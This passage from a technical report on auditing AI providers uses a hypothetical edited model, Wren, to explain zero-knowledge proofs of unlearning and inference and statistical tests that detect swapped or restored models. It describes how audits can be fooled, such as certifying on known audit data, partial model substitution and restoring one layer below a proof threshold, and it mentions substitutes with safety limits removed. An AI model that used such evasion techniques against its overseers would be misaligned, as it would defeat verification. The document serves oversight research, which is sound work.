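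The system also limits a company's ability to choose batches that imitate deleted data. A verifiable random function decides which records go into each batch. It produces random-looking numbers and a proof that the company calculated them correctly. If one of 1,024 records is deleted, a company free to choose its batches of ten has about 3.3 × 10²³ options. The random draw gives it 103 batches per pass through the data. This makes a suitable substitute far harder to find, although Wang and colleagues could not prove that the chance of finding one is negligible.

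Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because the copy will keep having the same effect. Wang and colleagues can detect such copies by comparing gradients, but it is less clear what to do about them, because a copy may belong to somebody who never asked for a deletion. This problem would be extreme for an ability like Wren's. Thousands of ordinary bank notices and news reports about fraud probably contribute to that ability, and a proof about a short list of deleted records would not cover them all.

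In tests by Wang and colleagues, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. The network had four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, or about 40 weights. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a thousand steps would take about 16 minutes to prove.

### Proofs that new weights follow from old ones

Larkfield doesn't claim to have retrained Wren, so a proof of its edit can leave out the original training and start from the February checkpoint. The closest published example is *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025), which considers a company whose customers have each adapted a model to their own private data on their own devices. The company wants some of the original training data removed from all the copies, but it may not look at the customers' weights, so it sends out a list M of weights to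 set to zero. Each device makes the change, adjusts its other weights to limit the damage, and proves to the company that it did so correctly.

The proof doesn't repeat the search for the best adjustment. It only checks that the answer is right. If δ is the total change to the weights, the main conditions are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \delta, \qquad (\theta_{\text{new}})_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \in M, \qquad (F\delta)_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin M$$

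F is a matrix that estimates how much each change would harm the model's performance on the customer's data. The last condition holds only for the least harmful adjustment. Take a model with two weights, 2 and 3, where the company wants the first set to zero, and let

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The device reports new weights of 0 and 4, so δ = (−2, 1). The verifier needs only one multiplication, which gives Fδ = (−3, 0). The second entry is zero, so the adjustment is correct.

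For ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million weights, the proof took about two hours to produce and ten minutes to check, and was about 400 megabytes. By scaling up measurements of smaller pieces, Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a single pass of gradient ascent would take 4.9 million hours, or about 560 years. They estimate about 2,900 years for full retraining.

The roles are reversed in Larkfield's case, where the company would have to prove something to the public, but the mathematics works in either direction. It would also suit targeted weight edits such as ROME, which calculates its change with a fixed formula. That formula contains the inverse of a large matrix C, but the prover could supply the vector a = C⁻¹k and let the verifier check that Ca = k, which is much easier to prove. The remaining inputs to the formula come from running the model and from a short search,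 so the proof would have to cover those too, or the verifier would have to trust them.

Fine-tuning has no such shortcut, because each step depends on the one before. A proof of fine-tuning has to cover every step, including the backward pass that calculates the gradients. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems that do this. The largest model in the comparison is an image network with 10.1 million weights, and a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove each of its training steps. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about ten days. Fine-tuning with an adapter changes fewer weights, but the proof would still have to cover the computation through the whole model. For a language model with billions of weights, having an auditor repeat the fine-tuning is much more realistic than proving it cryptographically.

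### Proving the result instead

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. Their system proves what score a committed model gets on text that an auditor chooses. Although its name stands for "proof of training", it doesn't prove how the model was trained.

The auditor first specifies how to calculate the score and what range is acceptable. The company then commits to its weights, and the auditor reveals the test text only after that. The company runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports. The score can be the loss on a passage, the difference in loss between two groups of passages, or a measure of how readily the model refuses. The proof can also compare the model with an earlier committed checkpoint.

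Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The researchers got these figures by measuring individual operations on artificial inputs and adding up the results for a single text of 512 tokens, not by timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights, which a company has to do only once per checkpoint, takes a further 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and would take about half an hour for the largest at a similar rate per weight. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number form, which may behave slightly differently from the version that users get.

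With such proofs, outsiders would no longer have to trust a company's reported log-probability gap. An auditor could write 300 fake fraud alerts and have Larkfield prove the loss on each one under the committed February and March weights. If Wren had 1.1 billion weights and each proof took the reported 53 seconds, the 600 proofs would take about nine hours. The result would show that these alerts had become less probable in the committed model, but not that the model had lost the ability to write such alerts.

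| Work | What the proof establishes | Model tested | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | The agreed deletion ran, and deleted records have not returned | Linear regression, 100 records | 53 seconds to 5 minutes | 20 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | One step of retraining left out the masked data | About 40 weights | 0.94 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
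| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | One training step was correct | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| Maheri and colleagues | The new weights equal the agreed operation applied to the old ones | About 86 million weights | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | A committed model gets a certain score on the auditor's text | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds (sum of parts) | Under 0.5 seconds |

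### A correct procedure and a good result

Maheri and colleagues state explicitly that a proof that the developer followed a procedure doesn't show that the procedure worked. In their main experiment, accuracy on the data to be forgotten fell from 89.5 to 50.2 per cent, almost the same as the 50.1 per cent of a retrained model. They had to measure accuracy separately, and Larkfield's proof would be just as valid if the company had sent out a useless list of weights. The proof also doesn't show that anybody deleted the old model.

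The same is true of targeted edits. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME suppresses facts rather than overwriting them, so even a perfect proof that Larkfield had applied ROME would show only that Larkfield had suppressed the facts.

Proofs about results can mislead too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can get a valid certificate for a model that scores over 99 per cent on those data and under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. The certificate is valid because the cryptography proves only the model's accuracy on the audit dataset, although the auditor wants to know how the model would perform on other data.

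Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described, and the other three would be if the auditor used public data, as their designers had suggested. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, on data such as census and credit records. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, but the weakness comes from the order of events, not the type of model, so there is little reason to expect language models to be immune.

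The remedy is to use audit data that are independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues set out a fixed order for this:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the kind of data that the model will meet in use, and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the required standard on this sample.

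Because the provider can no longer change the model when it sees the sample, the result says something about other data as well. Suppose the standard is a true error rate of at most t. The auditor allows a margin δ for chance and passes the model if its error rate on n examples is at most t + δ. Except with a probability of at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

a model that meets the standard will pass, and a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ will fail. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is about 0.0007. Getting the same certainty with a margin of 1 point takes 40,000 examples.

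If Larkfield claimed that Wren complies with at most 1 per cent of requests for fake alerts, a pass on 10,000 fresh requests would show only that the true rate was at most 5 per cent. The formula works for any error rate, so it gives a loose limit when failures are rare. If none of the 10,000 requests produced an alert, the limit would be 0.03 per cent by the rule of three. Both figures apply only to the kind of request the auditor sampled.

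The auditor can't reuse the sample, because the provider has now seen it. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for every audit, hiding the data from the provider with further cryptography, or checking continuously on real users' requests. They doubt that any scheme based on public test data can be secure. The protocol by Liang and colleagues correctly has the company commit before it sees the text, but this only helps if the text is also new. If an auditor waits for Larkfield's commitment and then picks a well-known benchmark, Larkfield may have had that data for years.

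The remedy doesn't work for claims about how a company trained its model, because the company chooses the training data and the auditor has nothing to sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that independent people could sign the records they contribute, so that the company can prove where its data came from, but they leave the details to future work. Signatures would suit records collected from users better than they would suit the refusals that Larkfield's own staff wrote for Wren. Larkfield could prove that it trained on exactly those refusals, but an auditor would still have to read them to judge whether they were good.

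## Detecting a swapped or restored model through the public service

Larkfield could prove that it edited Wren correctly and still go back to the February version in April. Going back is easy because the old checkpoint is a file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Loading it works the same way as any other release, and OpenAI did this when it rolled back GPT-4o. Larkfield might be tempted to go back if the edited Wren refused too many genuine bank notices and business customers complained.

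A reversal can also happen by accident, if some servers keep the old version or if software sends requests to the wrong servers. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found the faults. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

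Users could repeat the fraud-alert probes every week, but they would learn only how the model handles those requests. A statistical test of model identity checks whether the model has changed at all, and its prompts don't have to be about fraud. Unrelated prompts can work because training on one subject usually shifts a model's probabilities on others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code. After one pass through the 1,000 training examples, they could detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. They note that this may matter for unlearning and model editing, because it shows how hard it is to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one subject.

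### The question as a hypothesis test

A test of model identity compares two hypotheses about the weights θ:

$$H_0: \theta_{\text{now}} = \theta_{\text{then}} \qquad\qquad H_1: \theta_{\text{now}} \neq \theta_{\text{then}}$$

Users can't see the weights, so in practice they test whether the service still gives the same answers with the same probabilities. This is an imperfect test of whether the weights have changed, because identical weights give different answers if the company rewrites the hidden instructions, and slightly different weights may give answers that nobody can tell apart.

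A test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, often 5 per cent. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real change.

If Larkfield's claim is true, answers from February and March should differ, and answers from April onwards should match those from March. A difference between March and April is the more useful finding, because it shows that the service has changed since the edit and needs checking again.

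### Comparing samples of text

The test by Gao and colleagues needs only ordinary answers. In their main experiments they took 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens, and collected about ten per snippet from each of the two versions. The similarity k of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then compares average similarities:

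$$D = \bar{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \bar{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

If the two versions are the same model, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and D is close to zero.

Suppose the old version answers "a red car" and "a red bus", and the new one "a blue car" and "a blue van". The two old answers agree in two positions, and so do the two new ones. An old answer and a new one agree in 1.25 positions on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the four answers into new pairs and recalculates D. The other two pairings give 0 and −1.5. The real pairing has the highest D of the three, so the p-value is one third. Four answers are far too few to show that the versions differ.

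With 250 answers from each version, the test had a median power of 77 per cent against watermarked or quantised models. Quantising stores the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. When Gao and colleagues compared decoded text instead of tokens, as outsiders often must, the test always distinguished models from different families, but it distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, only 76 per cent of the time. Wren's February and March versions would probably be even more similar to each other.

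In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, which are addresses where a company offers a particular model to other people's software. The endpoints offered four versions of Llama, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost about $146 a year per endpoint, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

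### Tracking one token

The method that Chauvin and colleagues propose costs 14 cents a year. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, because the service processes each request alongside other people's and may use different hardware each time. The method therefore averages many replies. If token i has an average log probability of a_i in the first period and b_i in the second, then for n tokens

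$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| a_i - b_i \right|$$

For example, if the values for three tokens change from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4, S is 0.2. Shuffling the replies between the two periods shows how large S can get by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of the weights. The single token separated altered from unaltered models with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with adapters was much harder to detect because it changed the weights less. After 256 steps on one model, the change was about 250 times smaller than with full fine-tuning. If Larkfield made its edit with a small adapter, users could easily miss the adapter's removal.

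The method also depends on the company providing log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded provided them.

### A field study of silent changes

Chauvin and colleagues also sent their "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers, once an hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same.

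Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, but this explains only part of the difference. The 37 endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation. Endpoints from the other seven providers had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. A company that hosts somebody else's model may often change its software or numerical precision, so these changes may not involve new weights.

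The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. So there is no independent record of what happened, and nothing shows that any of the 37 was a return to an older model.

### False alarms

Frequent checks create a problem of their own, which the following arithmetic illustrates (it is not from the study). Checking 189 endpoints every hour for 120 days takes

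$$189 \times 24 \times 120 \approx 544{,}000 \text{ tests}$$

The study's 42.8 endpoint-years of observation amount to about 375,000 hourly tests. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be about 375 false alarms even if no model ever changed, which is ten times the number of changes the study reported. At the conventional rate of 5 per cent, there would be nearly 19,000.

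Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Random variation should rarely produce such a jump, but nobody can calculate how often it did without a list of real changes. The rule also misses small changes like the 0.2 shift in the example, however consistent they are, so the field study was less sensitive than the laboratory results suggest.

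A newspaper watching only Wren would have an easier task. With hourly tests and a 0.1 per cent error rate, it could expect about nine false alarms a year, and it could repeat the test with fresh samples after each alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that a test and its repeat would both give false alarms is one in a million.

Outsiders can also accumulate evidence over time, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) do in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Such methods turn each result into a score that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, and multiply the scores together. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring continues. Their system sends 800 short requests per check. In trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation at the next check,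 but needed 18 checks to detect a slight change in how randomly the model picked its words.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

B3IT, the detector in Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper, is almost as sensitive as tracking log probabilities but needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", for which two tokens are practically tied as the most probable reply.

The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If two tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is

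$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

Two tied tokens each appear half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05, its share rises to only 51 per cent at the ordinary temperature of 1, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 99 per cent, so an input that used to produce two different answers now nearly always produces the same one.

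B3IT works in four steps:

1. Send many very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each of them three times.
4. Compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones, and average the differences over the five inputs.

If two answers to an input are equally likely, all three samples for that input will agree by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five inputs in only about one in a thousand checks.

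On altered models like those in the earlier study, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 for about the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. B3IT fails where a service hides the model's reasoning, because users can't see the model's first token.

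The researchers also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Users who missed the notice would still have been requesting the old model by name.

### Comparing the service with a known copy

All these tests can compare a service with its earlier behavior. The rank-based uniformity test compares the service with a copy of the model that the tester runs. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025; ICLR 2026), Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed the test for open-weight models. An auditor who had received the March checkpoint from Larkfield could also use it to check whether that file matches the public service.

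The tester sends 100 ordinary user requests to the service once each, and to the local copy 100 times each. Each answer gets a score based on how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens its words stand. The tester then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones, as a fraction r between 0 and 1. If both are the same model, these fractions should be spread evenly, with about ten in each tenth of the range. The test measures the departure from an even spread:

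$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - e_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

Here n is the number of requests, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest fraction, and eᵢ is where that fraction would lie if the fractions were perfectly evenly spread. The sum is zero when the spread is perfectly even, and a large ω² means that the service's answers are unusual for the model it is supposed to be running.

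Zhu and colleagues also considered services that use a substitute for only some requests. They averaged the test's power over every share of substituted requests, so a score near 1 means that the test detects even small shares. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute had hidden instructions to ignore its safety limits, and 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits per weight. It missed most 8-bit versions, scoring at most 0.13. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

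### The case against software-only tests

In April 2025, before most of these methods existed, Cai, Shi and colleagues concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that no generally usable software test could reliably expose a provider determined to hide a swap. Their two main reasons were that a substitute may be too similar to the original and that a provider can adapt to the test.

Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version were between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. The two versions also had nearly the same benchmark scores. When asked what it was, the model revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could change its answer. Model Equality Testing worked on some large models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, it flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest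 one.

The formula for D explains why partial substitution is so hard to detect. If a share q of Wren's requests goes to the February model and the rest to the March one, then apart from sampling error

$$D(\text{now}, \text{March}) = q^2 \, D(\text{February}, \text{March})$$

With q at one fifth, only 4 per cent of the original distance remains.

Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, but found them unstable. Many companies also withhold them. Later methods partly address these problems by averaging to reduce the effect of the instability, or by using border inputs, which don't require log probabilities. The newer tests also detect very small amounts of fine-tuning, which is more relevant than quantisation when checking whether an edit has been reversed. But they can't guarantee detection if a provider recognises the tests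 and treats them differently. Cai and colleagues therefore recommended secure hardware, which can show what software and weights a service is running.

### Allowing for legitimate changes

A more sensitive test also detects more changes that have nothing to do with the weights. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lead to false accusations against honest providers. The team ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine acceptable configurations, for example with different system prompts or with its reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning off, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test both rejected the genuine model every time. Collecting more data makes false accusations more likely, because the configurations really do produce different outputs. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence only with the default configuration, quadrupling the data raised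 the average rate of false accusations from 24 to 37 per cent.

CertClaim, their method for auditing coding assistants, starts from a list of authorised deployments. The auditor runs the genuine model in each of them on sample coding tasks, gives similar tasks to the service, and calculates a p-value for each deployment g on the list. It rejects the provider's claim only if

$$\max_{g} \; p_g \le 0.05$$

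In other words, no authorised deployment may be a plausible explanation of the results.

The auditor combines several measurements, all of which must be consistent with a single deployment. Suppose the service's way of working has a p-value of 0.40 with reasoning on and 0.001 with it off, while its choice of words has a p-value of 0.001 with reasoning on and 0.30 with it off. Each measurement is consistent with the claim under one setting, but neither setting fits both measurements. CertClaim takes the smaller p-value for each setting and doubles it because there are two measurements. This gives 0.002 for each setting, so CertClaim rejects the claim.

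Across 18 combinations of models, software and tasks, CertClaim kept false accusations within the permitted rate and reached an average AUC of 0.99. None of six earlier methods averaged above 0.77. One substitute, a copy of Qwen whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, is close to Wren's case. Audits based on the assistant's behaviour detected it only 22.5 per cent of the time with one batch of tasks, but every time with four. With separate test prompts added, one batch was enough. CertClaim was less reliable at detecting models made by blending a little of another model's weights into the original. Lu and colleagues prove that no test with a controlled rate of false accusations can reliably detect a substitute that behaves almost exactly like an authorised deployment.

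The list of authorised deployments matters to Wren because CertClaim treats a new system prompt as a legitimate change. If Larkfield's edit was a sentence in the hidden instructions, every deployment on the list must include that sentence. Otherwise, Larkfield could delete it and still pass. The auditor also needs genuine answers for comparison. For closed models, Lu and colleagues collect these from the developer's own service, which is reasonable for checking a reseller. But when the developer is under suspicion, the auditor needs answers collected soon after the edit from every deployment on the list.

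| Method | What the tester needs | Requests to the service per check | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both periods | About 250 | $146, with the requests spread over ten hours |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour, compared in groups of 24 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text at the lowest temperature | 15 | $2.20 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | 100 | No published figure |
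| CertClaim | Genuine answers from every authorised deployment | Six coding sessions, plus test prompts | No published figure |

### Recognising a return to the old model

An alarm shows that the service has changed, but not what changed. In December 2025, the system run by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. In the log-probability study, one endpoint began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens.

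To recognise a return to the February model, users need samples from before and after the edit, collected with the same prompts and settings and including any log probabilities. After an alarm in April, they can compare the new answers with both sets.

| Distance from February's answers | Distance from March's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The old model, or one very like it, is back |
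| Large | Small | The edited model is still in use |
| Large | Large | Something else, such as a new update, new instructions or different hardware |
| Small | Small | The test can't tell the two versions apart |

Leshin and colleagues used this kind of comparison to tell apart several providers that served the same open model, Kimi K2. Each provider's answers were more similar to each other than to any other provider's answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further with resellers of AI models by estimating both which model is answering and what share of the requests it receives.

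The distance D can also give a rough estimate of that share. Suppose D is 0.04 between February and March, 0.0225 between March and now, and 0.0025 between February and now. The square roots are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The last two add up to the first, as they should if the service is using only a mixture of the two old versions. Since 0.15 is three quarters of 0.20, about three quarters of the requests are going to the February model. Real measurements would be noisier, but if the last two roots added up to clearly more than the first, that would point to a third model or some other change.

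Border inputs can also suggest that a developer has restored an earlier model. Chauvin and colleagues found that one model's border inputs often remained on the border when another provider served the same model, but were on the border for a different model hardly more often than chance. If inputs that were on the border in February were off it in March and back on it in April, the developer may have restored the February weights.

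A restored checkpoint might run with April's hidden instructions or on new hardware, so its answers may not match February's exactly. Testing another of Larkfield's models at the same time would help show whether hardware or software caused the difference, because a change in either would probably affect both models. Larkfield could also bring the behaviour back by training the March model again, and the result might resemble neither saved sample. An alarm is a good reason to send Wren the fraud-alert probes again, whatever the comparison suggests.

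## Proving that the served answers come from the edited weights

Suppose an auditor's tests show that Wren's March checkpoint reliably refuses to write fake fraud alerts. That doesn't protect users if Larkfield's servers answer them with the February checkpoint. Statistical tests can suggest that a service has changed, but they can't show which weights produced a particular answer, so outsiders need evidence that ties the answer to the files the auditor examined.

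### Grok's published instructions

Publishing a file, such as Grok's system prompt, doesn't show that the servers use it. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt, or hidden instructions, for Grok's public account on X without authorisation. Two days later, xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called xAI's decision a first for a leading AI company.

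In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed a system prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that this text did not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison suggested publishing every new prompt automatically. That would prevent oversights, but outsiders would still have to trust that the servers load the published text.

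xAI's prompts are still public, but its GitHub page dates their last update to 18 November 2025 (the Future of Life Institute gives December 2025). The company updated other projects there as late as September 2026, and it released a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August 2026, according to the news list in its *Grok Voice 3.0*. Either Grok has kept the same instructions through several new models, or the published ones are out of date. If X's limits on images in January 2026 included new instructions, the published prompts don't contain them.

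Asking the chatbot for its instructions doesn't settle the question either. One user got Grok 4 Heavy to print what looked like its system prompt, but Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search.

### A proof for a single answer

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A proof of inference shows that the weights behind a published commitment produce a given answer to a given request. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights.

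Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, presents a system of this kind for companies that keep their weights and hidden instructions secret. It has five steps:

1. **Publish an identifier.** The company publishes a short value called `model_id`. This is a commitment to the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for picking tokens. A one-time proof shows that the committed files have the right form.
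2. **Record the computation.** While the model answers a request, the server saves the numbers that go into and come out of its main calculations. Otherwise it runs as usual.
3. **Commit to the recording.** Once the answer is complete, the company commits to the recording, the request and the answer together.
4. **Prove random pieces.** A random draw selects pieces of the computation, with costly pieces more likely to come up, and some of the generated tokens. For each piece, the company proves that the committed weights turn the recorded input into the recorded output, apart from normal rounding errors. For each token, it proves that the model's scores and the committed rule allow that choice.
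5. **Check the proof.** Anyone with the identifier, the request, the answer and the proof can check it on an ordinary computer.

In one version, the random draw comes from a hash of the commitments, so the company needs no outside help. But the company could discard an unfavourable draw and try again, so the proof has to cover 315 samples to stay reliable even after a huge number of attempts. In the other version, a customer or auditor supplies a random number after the company has committed to the recording. The proof then has to cover only 153 samples, but the guarantee is somewhat weaker.

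A valid proof shows that the company has a record of a computation leading from the committed weights to the answer. It doesn't show which machine did the work or when. If Wren's February and March versions would give the same answer to a request, Larkfield could serve the answer from the February version and prove it with the March weights, but the user would get the same answer either way.

The identifier alone doesn't show that Larkfield made the edit. Larkfield would also have to show that the weights behind it are the March checkpoint the auditor examined, and repeat this for every new identifier. Each identifier includes fresh random numbers and covers the hidden instructions as well as the weights, so outsiders can see that Larkfield has published a new one but can't tell whether Larkfield fixed a typo in the instructions or went back to the February weights.

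### What the proofs cost

Song's most complete test used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million weights. Committing to the weights took 94 seconds, and the one-time proof took about an hour. Generating one answer took 5.5 seconds. Proving it with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time, or 570 seconds with preparation, about a hundred times as long as generating the answer. The proof was 8 megabytes, and checking it took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. The paper also reports a 10-millisecond check, but for a small test calculation rather than a full answer.

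Recording the computation adds much less overhead. On a model with 4 billion weights, it reduced the server's throughput by 1 to 13 per cent, depending on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. Song also proved an answer from this larger model in 160 seconds, but with only six samples, far too few for a strong guarantee.

Because proofs take so much computation, Song suggests proving at most 1 per cent of answers. The company would commit to a recording of every answer, and a random draw would then decide which ones it had to prove. If proving an answer takes a hundred times as much computation as producing it, proving 1 per cent of answers would still roughly double the total.

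Random selection can work well against a company that often cheats. Suppose Larkfield secretly used the February weights for 1 per cent of Wren's answers, and had to prove a random 1 per cent of all answers. Out of 50,000 answers, it would have to prove about five that came from the February weights, with a more than 99 per cent chance of having to prove at least one. This helps only if the proof for such an answer would fail, which depends on how much of the computation is wrong.

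### What the default threshold misses

By default, the guarantee covers answers in which at least half of the computation, measured by cost, is wrong, or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. If a share f of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

$$(1-f)^k$$

FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three groups of computations: reading the request, writing the answer, and choosing tokens. If half of one group is wrong, the probability that all 105 samples from it miss the errors is about 2.5 × 10⁻³². Even a company that tried 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail to get them past the check.

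Song chose this threshold to catch providers that cut costs. A provider that secretly runs a smaller model gets nearly every piece of the computation wrong, so a threshold of one half is strict enough. In one of Song's tests, a substitute model got at least 82 per cent of the computation wrong. Reversing an edit, however, saves no money and may affect only a small part of the model.

Suppose Larkfield restored one edited layer of Wren, which made 4 per cent of the computation wrong. If the auditor supplied the random number, the 102 samples that check computation would include a wrong piece about 98 per cent of the time. If Larkfield could repeat the draw, as in the 315-sample version, it would need about 5,300 attempts on average to get a draw in which all 210 samples that check computation missed the errors. The default guarantee allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, so it covers only errors much larger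 than one restored layer.

A lower threshold requires more samples, and the work needed for the proof grows roughly in proportion. The last row of this table applies Song's formula to the 4 per cent example.

| Share of wrong computation covered by the guarantee | Samples | Cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 2 |
| 20% | 981 | 3 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 7 |
| 4% | 5,349 | 17 |

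Targeted edits can be even harder to detect. In the earlier three-by-three matrix example, the edit changed the output for the input (1, 2, 2) but not for (2, −1, 0). If Larkfield had committed to the edited matrix but used the old one, a sample with the first input would expose the substitution, but a sample with the second would pass.

In a real model, small differences can also fall within the allowance for rounding, which in Song's tests was typically 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for the kind of matrix that ROME edits. An auditor should therefore ask for proofs of Wren's answers to fraud-alert prompts, where the edit should make a difference, as well as proofs of random answers. The auditor should also measure in advance whether the February and March weights differ by more than that allowance on the fraud-alert prompts.

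Edits to the hidden instructions are much easier to protect. FlashProve-Next checks the committed instructions in full for every proof, so it catches a changed prompt regardless of the random draw. The proof links the instructions to the actual answers, which Grok's public prompts don't do, and the company could still keep the text secret. The first version of the system doesn't cover separate models that filter requests or answers, so if Larkfield's edit consisted of such a filter, a valid proof would not show that the filter was on.

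### Checking every layer or a few paths

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) avoids the threshold by proving every layer. The company commits to each layer's inputs and outputs and proves that the committed weights turn those inputs into those outputs. Each layer's output must match the next layer's input. If Larkfield restored one layer and this changed the answer, the committed weights would not produce that answer, so there would be no valid proof. An auditor can save time by checking only some of the layers, but this gives up the full guarantee.

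Computing time is again the main obstacle. On an ordinary processor, proving one layer of a very small model that represents each token with 128 numbers took 94 seconds. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million weights, Wang projects that proving a single pass would take about 14 minutes, with a GPU proving the layers one after another.

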